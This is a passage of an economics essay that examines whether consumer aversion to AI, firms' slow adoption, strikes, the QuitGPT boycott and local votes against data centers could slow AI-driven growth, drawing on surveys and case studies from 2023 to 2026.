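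A seller who expects customers to penalize AI work has a reason to keep quiet about using it, or even to lie. In *AI-washing* (2025), people who learned that a firm had falsely denied using AI had an opinion of it almost one standard deviation worse than people who learned that the denial was true. The gap probably reflects anger at the lie as well as dislike of AI, and a lie hurts a firm's reputation this way only if customers find out. As with genetically modified food, buyers can refuse AI work only if they can recognize it. The European Union's AI Act requires some labels, but Friedrichsen and colleagues note that a song with AI lyrics may need none if a human keeps final control.

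### Refusal or a discount

The table compares the experiments that bear most directly on demand.

| Work | Participants | Judged without labels | Effect of knowing that AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures (*Beauty Is Human*) | 9,152 | AI slightly overrepresented among favorites | Not tested |
| Short story (Abel and Johnson) | 654 | Not tested | Ratings fell by 0.28 standard deviations, with no clear change in bids |
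| Songs (Friedrichsen and colleagues) | 1,248 | AI preferred | Willingness to pay fell, mainly among pop listeners |
| Computer games (Conlon and Schwardmann) | 845 buyers | AI preferred | No clear change in bids |
| Crowdfunding (*How to Disclose?*) | Backers of real projects | Not possible | Projects did worse |

Hypothetical questions produce very different results. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI work. Abel and Johnson's results suggest that many of them wouldn't pay more if they had to spend real money.

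Most of these results suggest that people discount AI work rather than refuse it, and a discount is a weak brake. A reader who values a human story at 18 cents and an equally good AI story at 15.5 cents will buy the AI story once it is more than 2.5 cents cheaper. AI can produce a story for a small fraction of what a writer needs to earn, so a discount of this size would protect few writers.

However, an average doesn't show how many people refuse completely. Bids that are 14 percent lower on average could mean that everyone bids a little less, or that 14 percent of people bid nothing and the rest don't care. Those who bid nothing would sustain a market for human work at almost any price gap. The French auction of genetically modified food measured refusal directly, and 35 percent of people refused at any price. The games market offers only indirect evidence about AI. Bids for the AI's games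 were higher at every tenth of the distribution except the lowest, which is evidence against a large group of buyers who refused them entirely.

Human work may keep a larger premium where people value owning something rare. *Lessons from Alex Imas*, by Buteau, describes research by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which making a work exclusive raised bids for human art by 44 percent, and bids for AI art by less. This premium could survive an abundance of AI art, or even grow with it. But it depends on keeping the work scarce, so it can support expensive originals more easily than millions of jobs.

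Outside the arts, aversion to AI depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin and colleagues, pooled the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. It found that people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than a human and the task didn't need a personal approach. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives the example of skin cancer. AI can diagnose it at least as well as people can, but patients are reluctant to rely on AI because they want someone to consider their individual case. People tend to prefer AI for sales forecasts.

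Aversion therefore seems strongest in personal services and weaker in the business tasks that drive the feedback loops. A patient who insists on a human doctor preserves a human job, but does little to stop a chip maker from using AI to forecast demand or check designs.

### Whether aversion fades as AI improves

Aversion to AI could slow growth the way falling fertility did only if it increased as AI got better and more common. Most of the evidence suggests the opposite. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded to AI 0.21 standard deviations less favorably than to a human alternative. With a gap that size, a randomly chosen person responding to AI would be more favorable than one responding to a human alternative about 44 percent of the time. The gap was close to zero in the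 most recent years, and smaller in more realistic experiments. People reacted worst to robots and to uses such as transport and public safety.

This trend doesn't prove that experience reduces aversion, because AI, the people in the experiments and the questions all changed over those two decades. The decline was clearest for judgments of competence. People who avoid an AI tutor because it makes mistakes have less reason to avoid it once it stops making them, but that improvement doesn't address the objection of people who want a child to learn from a person. Average aversion can therefore fall toward zero as AI improves, even if just as many people hold the second objection.

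Experience with AI can raise or lower people's confidence in it. The game makers expected too little of AI at first and revised their view upward within minutes. The people who watched the admissions model lost confidence because they saw it miss by 23 percentiles on average, even though people missed by more. Dietvorst and colleagues expect that some level of accuracy would win people over, but in the airline task, a model with half the human error did not. An AI system may therefore need to be nearly free of visible mistakes, not just better than people, before those who watch it work stop losing confidence in it over its errors.

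None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people's preferences persist as circumstances change. Buying a one-minute game or the end of a story for a few cents is also very different from choosing a therapist for years or a school for a child. People might support human work less when the price gap is hundreds of dollars a month, but they may also care much more about who teaches their child than about who designed a game. Abel and Johnson add that their participants bid in private, whereas people might pay extra for human work when friends can see what they buy. A better test would offer the same families a human tutor and an AI tutor for several years and track their choices as the AI improves, the price gap widens and their own incomes rise.

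## What people and firms say about AI and how much they use it

Most people with internet access have been able to try a chatbot since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Surveys since then give some idea of whether people who worry about AI avoid using it.

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Fifty-two percent were more concerned and 9 percent were more excited, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points. The table combines the yearly answers to this question, from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, with figures on ChatGPT use from *Americans and AI 2026*, a report on a Pew survey of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues 2026).

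| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Have used ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 18% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 38% | 15% | Not asked |
| 2023 | 52% | 10% | 18% |
| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 23% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | 44% |

Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly changed since, while the share of adults who use ChatGPT has more than doubled. In 2026, Pew reworded its question about use, so the last increase is less certain than the others.

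Many people who disapprove of where AI is going still use it. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 63 percent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 49 percent used chatbots, so at least 12 percent did both. The true overlap is probably much larger. Adults under 30 are the most likely both to use AI and to expect it to harm society over the next 20 years.

People who fear what AI will do to society but still use it aren't necessarily being inconsistent, because someone who gives up a chatbot loses its help today and AI advances just as fast without them. About three in five users say chatbots make them more productive. Couples had private reasons to have fewer children, but people who fear AI's effect on society have no comparable reason to stop using it, and have more reason to vote for a law restricting it.

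American attitudes toward AI aren't typical of the world. In a Gallup survey of 37 countries, optimism outweighed concern overall, although worry was high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*).

Use is growing quickly worldwide. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, equal to about one in seven people on Earth, up from more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported in October 2026 that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Adding the two figures would count many people twice, and a monthly count includes anyone who opened the app once that month.

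A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). Companionship is one of the services that seemed most likely to stay human, so this is some evidence against the idea that a preference for people will limit growth. But about 93 percent of the whole group had a strong friendship in person, so most of those with an AI companion had a human friend too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, which could be either a cause or an effect. Among American adults, Pew found that only 4 percent use chatbots for companionship.

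### Who doesn't use chatbots

The share of US adults who don't use chatbots fell from 66 percent in 2024 to 51 percent in early 2026, though the rewording affects this comparison too. In *Why don't people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that non-use rises with age, from 34 percent of adults under 30 to 77 percent of those 65 and over. These figures don't show how many people tried chatbots and gave them up, but more people started using them than stopped over this period.

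Pew offered non-users five possible reasons and asked how much each one mattered.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The survey's list of reasons did not include harm to society or jobs, so it can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle. Very few cite social pressure. Genetically modified food became hard to sell partly because supermarkets feared losing customers who objected to it, whereas people who dislike chatbots put almost no pressure on others to avoid them.

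Among non-users, 67 percent consider it unlikely that they will use a chatbot within a year, including 40 percent (about a fifth of all adults) who consider it not at all likely. If everyone who considers it at least somewhat likely did start, the share of adults who use chatbots would rise from 49 to about 60 percent.

Search engines now put AI summaries above their results, and 60 percent of adults say they read them. Only 49 percent use chatbots, so at least 11 percent of adults read AI summaries without using a chatbot. Companies can reach people who haven't chosen to use AI by building it into products they already have.

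### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends a survey to about 200,000 businesses. When the Bureau first asked about AI, in September 2023, 3.7 percent had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) puts the figure at about 10 percent by late 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover AI in any business function. With the new wording, the share rose from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

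Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated that recent usage rates averaged 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and 21 to 24 percent for those with fewer than 50. Comparisons may soon get harder again because the Census Bureau changed its wording on October 19 in response to an executive order. It now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI.

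Firms have adopted AI a little faster than they planned to. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. The share using it in October was already above that range.

If all firms eventually adopt AI, the rise since November 2025 implies a logistic speed of about 0.5. At that speed, adoption takes about nine years to go from 10 to 90 percent, compared with 30 for electric motors in factories and 38 for AT&T's dial telephones. The comparison overstates AI's relative speed, because a factory counted as electric only to the extent that electricity drove its machines, while a firm counts as an AI user if it used AI once in two weeks.

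### Why estimates range from 25 to 90 percent

Other sources report far more AI adoption than the Census Bureau does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from late 2025. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) adds figures from the consulting firm McKinsey and the business payments company Ramp. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), by Census economists, analyzes the Bureau's own survey in more detail.

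| What it measures | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | October 2026 | 25% | Kent Applied |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | Winter 2025–2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| US workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 56% | Benaich |
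| US workers whose firm has adopted any AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| People worldwide whose organization regularly uses AI | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

The estimates vary partly because some surveys count firms and others count the people who work in them. Firms with at least 250 employees are 0.9 percent of American firms but provide 56 percent of jobs. If 80 percent of those firms and 20 percent of the rest used AI, 21 percent of all firms would use it, but those firms would provide 54 percent of jobs.

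Allen thinks differences of this kind are probably the biggest cause of the variation, but weighting alone leaves much of it unexplained. In winter 2025–2026, weighting by employees raised the Census figure from 18 to 32 percent, which closed less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78 percent.

The rest probably depends on what people count as use and on who answers. The Census Bureau originally worded its question to capture substantial use, and firms may still understand it that way. Executives may feel pressure to report that they use AI. Ramp counts any payment to an AI company as use, and its data cover only businesses that chose to be its customers. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that Ramp's data leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organizations with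 over $1 billion in revenue.

The Census figure is probably too low. In the Bureau's survey, firms where at least one worker uses AI for some task accounted for 41 percent of employment. But in a separate survey, 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI themselves. Since many AI users have colleagues who don't use it, the share of workers at firms with at least one user should be clearly higher than 41 percent. Either many firms don't know their employees use AI, or workers count very minor uses. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) note in their poster for *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* that only about one in ten businesses answered the Bureau's detailed questions.

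### Shallow use and small effects

Most firms that have adopted AI make limited use of it. In the Census data, 57 percent of them use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and 66 percent use it only to help with tasks that people still do. Bonney and colleagues found that 71 percent of the firms that had used AI to replace any tasks had replaced only a small number.

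British data are similar. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that, among businesses with at least ten employees, the share using AI rose from about 12 percent in late 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026. Only 10 percent of those users called their use extensive, or 3.5 percent of all businesses of that size.

Firms report only small effects from AI so far. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but for only 1.5 hours a week on average. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years.

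The executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Their employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. The executives' forecast would add less than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which is very small compared with growth of 30 percent. But executives may not be good at forecasting the effects of a technology that is changing this fast.

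Few firms say they have cut jobs because of AI. In the Census figures that Tabarrok reports, 2.0 percent of firms said in winter 2025–2026 that AI had reduced their employment over six months, and 2.3 percent said AI had increased it. Both shares were slightly higher two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But a firm can avoid hiring without reporting a cut, and most of the firms surveyed use AI only lightly. Census economists found that firms using AI in more functions were more likely to report job losses.

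### Why firms hold back

The barriers to AI adoption that firms report depend on the question. When YouGov asked small British businesses about the main barriers, 65 percent named reliability and accuracy, 51 percent data security and privacy, 33 percent regulation and 30 percent the cost of switching. The ONS asked what had prevented or delayed adoption in the last three months, and 41 percent of businesses with at least ten employees reported no barriers. Lack of expertise was among the most common answers, named by about 18 percent of businesses with 100 to 249 employees. Fewer businesses named employees' concerns or regulation. Most firms can therefore list risks, but those risks prevent or delay adoption at relatively few of them in a given quarter.

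Staff reluctance seems to be a minor obstacle overall. Workers often adopt AI before their employers do, and 55 percent of employed people in Britain used it for work or education in mid-2026. Kristina McElheran suggests in an MIT Sloan article that inertia and the cost of adjusting may be the biggest barriers, as they were for the internet and word processors.

Errors and liability matter most where mistakes are expensive. Suppose an employee handles an insurance claim for $10 and gets 1 percent of claims wrong, while AI handles it for $1 and gets 5 percent wrong. AI is cheaper overall if the average mistake costs less than $225. If its error rate falls to 2 percent, that limit rises to $900. Caution about errors fades as AI gets more accurate, unless firms respond by giving it bigger tasks, where each mistake costs more.

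A firm usually has to pay for its AI's mistakes. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Insurance could spread such losses, but the *Financial Times* reported in late 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A firm without coverage would bear a rare but very large loss alone, which gives it a reason to hold back from using AI even if AI is cheaper on average.

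### Reversals and cheap Chinese models

Some companies have given work back to people. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. But it kept the assistant, and by late 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 agents.

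In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank workers' union objected that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized and withdrew the cuts.

In both cases, the company changed course because the service wasn't good enough. A better system could remove that reason, although some of Klarna's customers may always want a person. Two cases can't show how common reversals are, but the rising Census figures show that they are rarer than new adoptions.

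Other firms have adopted AI despite warnings. Many of the cheapest capable models are Chinese and have open weights, so anyone can download and run them on their own computers. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted such models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and worked well. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to *The Record*, a cybersecurity news site.

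Security is the second most common worry in YouGov's list, yet these firms evidently decided that the savings were worth the risk. A company that runs its own copy of a model may be able to keep its data in-house, so cheap open models can ease one security concern while raising another. Cheap open models also weaken any brake that works through price. American AI companies earn less if firms refuse to pay their prices, but those firms can still automate the work with a cheaper model.

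### Call centers

Customer service is one of the first large occupations where AI could do much of the job. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reports that global call center employment has fallen by just under 2 percent a year since its December 2023 peak, for a total drop of 5.3 percent. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but this doesn't prove that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who left call center jobs took other jobs in customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay.

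The fall is small compared with what the technology might allow. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents and found that an early AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. If every call center made the same gain and customers didn't call more often, employment would fall by 13 percent, even if AI handled no calls on its own.

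Either many call centers haven't made such gains or they now handle more calls, and both are plausible. The Philippine industry association reports that its members, which also do other outsourced work, added about 60,000 workers in 2025. Cheaper service can attract more work, and a country with low wages can win contracts from richer countries while the worldwide total shrinks. Customers' preference for a human voice may also be slowing the decline, but it hasn't stopped the decline.

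### How much of the gap is choice

Nearly all of the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for is a matter of choice, in the narrow sense that no law or shortage prevents them from using it more. Probably much less of the gap comes from people who would still refuse AI if it were better and cheaper. A reasonable guess is that a fifth of American adults would, since that is the share who don't use chatbots and consider it not at all likely that they will within a year. Many of them are past working age, so their refusal has little direct effect on production.

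Firms' stated plans are a poor guide to whether they will keep refusing AI. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that in a British government survey in 2025, 80 percent of businesses neither used AI nor planned to, and 51 percent considered it irrelevant to their operations. *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, surveyed another 3,503 businesses by phone in early 2026. The share using AI had doubled from 16 to 32 percent, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026).

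At most about 4 percent of businesses in 2025 were planning to start using AI. Even if all of them did, another 12 percent of businesses must have started without planning to, leaving aside sampling error and newly founded firms. That is about one in seven of the businesses that had ruled AI out a year earlier.

More of the gap comes from businesses using AI lightly than from businesses not using it at all. If every British business in the ONS data used AI, and the same share of users as now used it extensively, extensive users would rise from 3.5 to 10 percent of businesses. If no new businesses adopted AI but all current users used it extensively, the share would be 35 percent. Current users don't object to AI itself, and they hold back mostly because of a lack of skills, the risk of errors and the work of reorganizing.

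## Strikes, boycotts and local votes against AI

An employee who is alone in refusing to work with AI is easy to replace, and one canceled subscription barely affects an AI company's revenue. Unions, boycott campaigns and towns increase the effect of such refusals by organizing them. Strikes and votes turn private choices into collective action, while a boycott only coordinates private choices, since any customer can ignore it.

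| Case | Demand | Leverage | Result | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dockworkers, 2024 | Higher pay and no automation | Closing 36 ports | A 62% raise, no full automation, and a new job for each semi-automated crane | Semi-automation keeps expanding |
| Hollywood writers and actors, 2023 | Higher pay and limits on AI | Stopping film and TV production | Rules on credit, consent and payment | Studios can use AI on these terms |
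| Opponents of driverless vehicles, since 2023 | Bans, or a human on board | Blocking cars and lobbying | California's governor vetoed two bills on trucks | Waymo's rides rose fivefold in a year |
| ChatGPT boycott, 2026 | An end to OpenAI's political and military ties | Canceled subscriptions | A reported 700,000 cancellations | Many users moved to other chatbots |
| Data center votes, November 2026 | Bans, pauses and restrictions | Control over land and permits | The industry lost 40 of 41 | Little delay in 2027, more risk in 2028 |

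### The dockworkers' bottleneck

In October 2024, 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. According to The Maritime Executive, the union had said it would accept neither automation nor semi-automation, in which a crane does part of the work by itself and a person does the rest.

The three-day strike raised shipping prices and created backlogs at 36 ports, the law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) reported. Few other workers can disrupt trade this much, because importers have no quick alternative to a closed coast and employers can't train thousands of crane operators in a week. President-elect Donald Trump also took the union's side that December, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*.

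The employers agreed to raise pay by 62 percent over six years, and the two sides reached a deal on automation in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that ports got more freedom to introduce new technology but had to hire workers when they did, and that full automation was ruled out. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reports that they must add one job per semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use. Even with the added job, a semi-automated crane needs less labor than a conventional one. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to its 116.

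A union with unusually strong leverage therefore made automation more expensive and limited it, but automation continues. The added cost is fairly low compared with the crane itself, which costs millions. A full-time job at the new top rate of $63 an hour costs about $131,000 a year in wages, or a few times that if the crane has to be staffed around the clock. Dockworkers on the West Coast made a similar bargain in 1960, when they accepted shipping containers in return for better pay and pensions and a guaranteed number of jobs.

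### Writers, actors and other unions

American film and television writers went on strike in May 2023 and actors in July, which stopped most production for months. Under the writers' contract, studios can't credit AI as a writer or force a writer to use it, and they have to tell writers when material they give them came from AI. The actors' contract requires studios to get an actor's consent for a digital copy and to pay the actor for it.

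Video game performers won similar terms in 2025 after a strike of almost eleven months. They can also suspend their consent during a strike, so that companies can't use digital copies of them to make new material. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and AI that copies the performers' work reduces that need, a problem dockworkers don't yet have.

These contracts mostly settle who decides how AI is used and who gets paid. They also cover only some types of work and some countries. In 2025, Netflix said it had used generative AI to show a building collapsing in an Argentine series, finishing the scene ten times as fast as with ordinary effects.

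Most disputes in 2026 were also about the terms on which AI is used. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied in May for stronger AI protections, higher wages and affordable health care (Smith 2026, *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*). American refinery workers want to keep managers from using AI to track their movements, rate their productivity and discipline them automatically (Le Trehondat 2026, *États-Unis*). They could shut down a refinery, but their demand would not restrict other uses of AI. Unions are also divided internally, with leaders who embrace AI and members who object (Arria 2026, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*).

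None of these workers has much control over a loop that drives AI, and working near an AI company isn't enough to provide it. About 14,000 security guards at the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorized a strike in September 2026, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). But they work for staffing agencies, and they were protesting what they considered unfair labor practices.

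Chip workers and electricians have much more power, at least over the hardware loop. In July 2024, a union at Samsung Electronics, a leading maker of the memory chips that AI uses, began an open-ended strike for better pay. Samsung said that production continued. American construction unions have mostly supported data centers, which give their members well-paid work. The workers best placed to stop the hardware loop earn their living from it, so they have more reason to demand a share of the gains than to slow it down.

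### Driverless vehicles

Drivers oppose driverless vehicles because they fear for their jobs, while other residents complain about accidents and blocked streets. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on its hood. In February 2024, a crowd in the city's Chinatown burned a taxi owned by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. The Teamsters, a union that represents many truck drivers, sought legislation. California's lawmakers twice passed bills requiring a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

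Waymo's paid driverless rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. Taxi drivers have almost no leverage to stop this growth, because striking sends their passengers to the driverless competitor. Safety failures have hurt driverless taxi companies more than protests have. Waymo's rival Cruise lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxis a year later.

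### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign so far, QuitGPT, began in January 2026. Its organizers objected to political donations by OpenAI's leadership and to the company's government contracts, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. The campaign grew quickly a few weeks later, when talks between the Trump administration and Anthropic over military use of AI broke down and OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) describes a protest outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3.

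The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from their usual level, while downloads fell 13 percent. The boycott's organizers claimed 2.5 million signatures. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* (2026) reports a lower number of people leaving. If all 700,000 had paid the standard $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost about $168 million a year, less than 1 percent of the more than $20 billion in annualized revenue it reported for the end of 2025.

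The boycott's lasting effect is hard to measure because ChatGPT was already losing market share to Google's Gemini and other rivals. Nolan (2026) reported this decline in early February in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. However, OpenAI's user numbers kept growing.

Other chatbots were about as good as ChatGPT, so leaving it was easy, but switching did little to slow AI because a subscription that moves from OpenAI to Anthropic still pays for AI research. A boycott of one company can punish that company, but it slows the loop only if customers give up AI altogether, which QuitGPT mostly didn't ask them to do.

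Campaigns against firms that merely use AI have also had small effects. In April 2025, the language app Duolingo announced that it would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work AI could do. Angry users said they were deleting the app. Duolingo's chief executive later said the backlash had kept growth in daily users at the low end of the company's forecast, but their number still rose 40 percent in a year, and the company went on using AI.

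### The votes on data centers

Local opposition to data centers is different from the other cases because every AI loop depends on data centers. AI companies use them to train models and run experiments, chip designers use them to run their software, and everyone else uses them when they ask a chatbot a question.

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), 21 of the measures were in Ohio, where some towns banned all data centers and others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.

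Voters worried about electricity and water supplies, noise, and how much land data centers use. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility bills and pollution. Tax breaks also caused resentment, especially in Texas, where the state's sales tax exemption costs nearly $3.3 billion by one estimate (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*).

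Hardly any of the reasons people give for opposing data centers concern what AI does, and people can want AI services without wanting a data center nearby. Kump (2026), in *Where Do the Data Centers Go When Every Town Says No?*, reports that about three in four voters oppose a new data center in their own community. The same essay cites an Adobe forecast that AI would send 159 percent more traffic to American shopping sites on Thanksgiving than a year earlier.

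### Blocked and planned capacity

Estimates of the damage to the industry range from very large to almost nothing, partly because they measure different things.

| Period in 2026 | What it counts | Amount | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed | 75 projects, $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June | The same | 45 projects, $68 billion | Data Center Watch |
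| July–September | Projects that opposition stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion | Relae |
| July–September | Investment canceled after opposition | $130 billion | Heatmap Pro |
| October | Capacity that local moratoriums will probably delay | 3 projects, 2.3 gigawatts | SemiAnalysis |

The first four rows come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap found that developers had canceled at least $260 billion of investment by the end of September, and that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

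These dollar amounts include many early-stage projects, which are the most likely to fail, and developers might never have built some of them even without opposition. The amounts are also hard to convert into data center capacity. A one-gigawatt data center, which uses roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs perhaps $50 billion with its chips. At that price, $260 billion would buy about 5 gigawatts. If the announced sums cover only buildings and power equipment, the total could be 20 gigawatts.

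The last row is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed projects one by one. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarizes the result. Areas with moratoriums (temporary bans) contained about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity, but only 2.3 gigawatts of it was likely to be delayed. For comparison, 38 gigawatts was due to open in the United States in 2027. Most of the other projects in those areas already had legal protection or didn't need the blocked permit until after the moratorium ended. SemiAnalysis's count excludes a statewide freeze in Texas and projects that developers had abandoned, so it doesn't contradict Heatmap's count.

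Opposition could have more effect in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects the country to add 62.2 gigawatts that year, most of it not yet under construction and close to 30 percent of it in Texas (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*). Texas began auditing requests to connect to its grid in August and stopped issuing environmental permits for data centers in September. Gina Hinojosa, who takes office as governor on January 19, has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes new rules. If those rules take effect in late summer, the freeze will have lasted nearly a year.

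Even if every Texas project due in 2028 slipped into 2029, the country would still add about 44 gigawatts in 2028, more than in 2027. Construction would slow only if several large states stopped at once. Barkin and colleagues put roughly 30 gigawatts of the 2028 total in states where a candidate for governor wanted a pause. Without that capacity, additions would fall to about 32 gigawatts. Much of it will probably open on time, since many projects already have the permits they need. A pause would delay the others without necessarily ending them.

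Local opposition is only one cause of delay. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) describes a $165 billion project in New Mexico delayed by local opposition, permit problems and power shortages. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces a widespread claim, that half of the American data center capacity planned for 2026 would be late or canceled, to an article about a shortage of electrical parts, which had little to do with local opposition.

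### Where rejected projects go

A town can reject a data center on its own land but usually can't block one on neighboring land. In May 2026, the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, voted 6 to 1 against a proposed data center on city land. In June, the federal government approved the project on public land nearby, and in July the developer withdrew its application to the city.

Kump describes other places where local opponents have less power. A 2025 law in West Virginia exempts certain data centers from county and town rules, including those on zoning and noise. The federal Bureau of Land Management is considering at least 35 applications related to data centers in six western states. Meta is spending more than $50 billion on a campus in a Louisiana parish where nearly a quarter of residents live in poverty.

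Only the Boulder City case clearly shows a rejected project moving. The others show that developers have other places to build, and Meta may have chosen Louisiana for its cheap power and tax breaks regardless of other towns' decisions. Moving also delays a project, because the new site needs its own power connection. Still, a local ban probably reduces total capacity by much less than the size of the project it stops, just as guild bans on machines had a limited effect when the next town allowed them.

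### Whether resistance grows with AI

To slow growth as falling fertility did, resistance to AI would have to strengthen as AI-driven growth speeds up. Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. American local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to Davis and Olson. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the first three months of the year. By September, some governments were restricting data centers before anyone had proposed one, according to Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

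Opposition grows partly because each new data center gives more people a reason to object. But they object to construction, and AI can also advance through better software on existing computers, which neighbors won't notice. Developers can remove some of these objections by paying for grid upgrades or using less water. Of the 20 candidates for governor whom Barkin and colleagues tracked, 11 wanted conditions like these instead of a pause.

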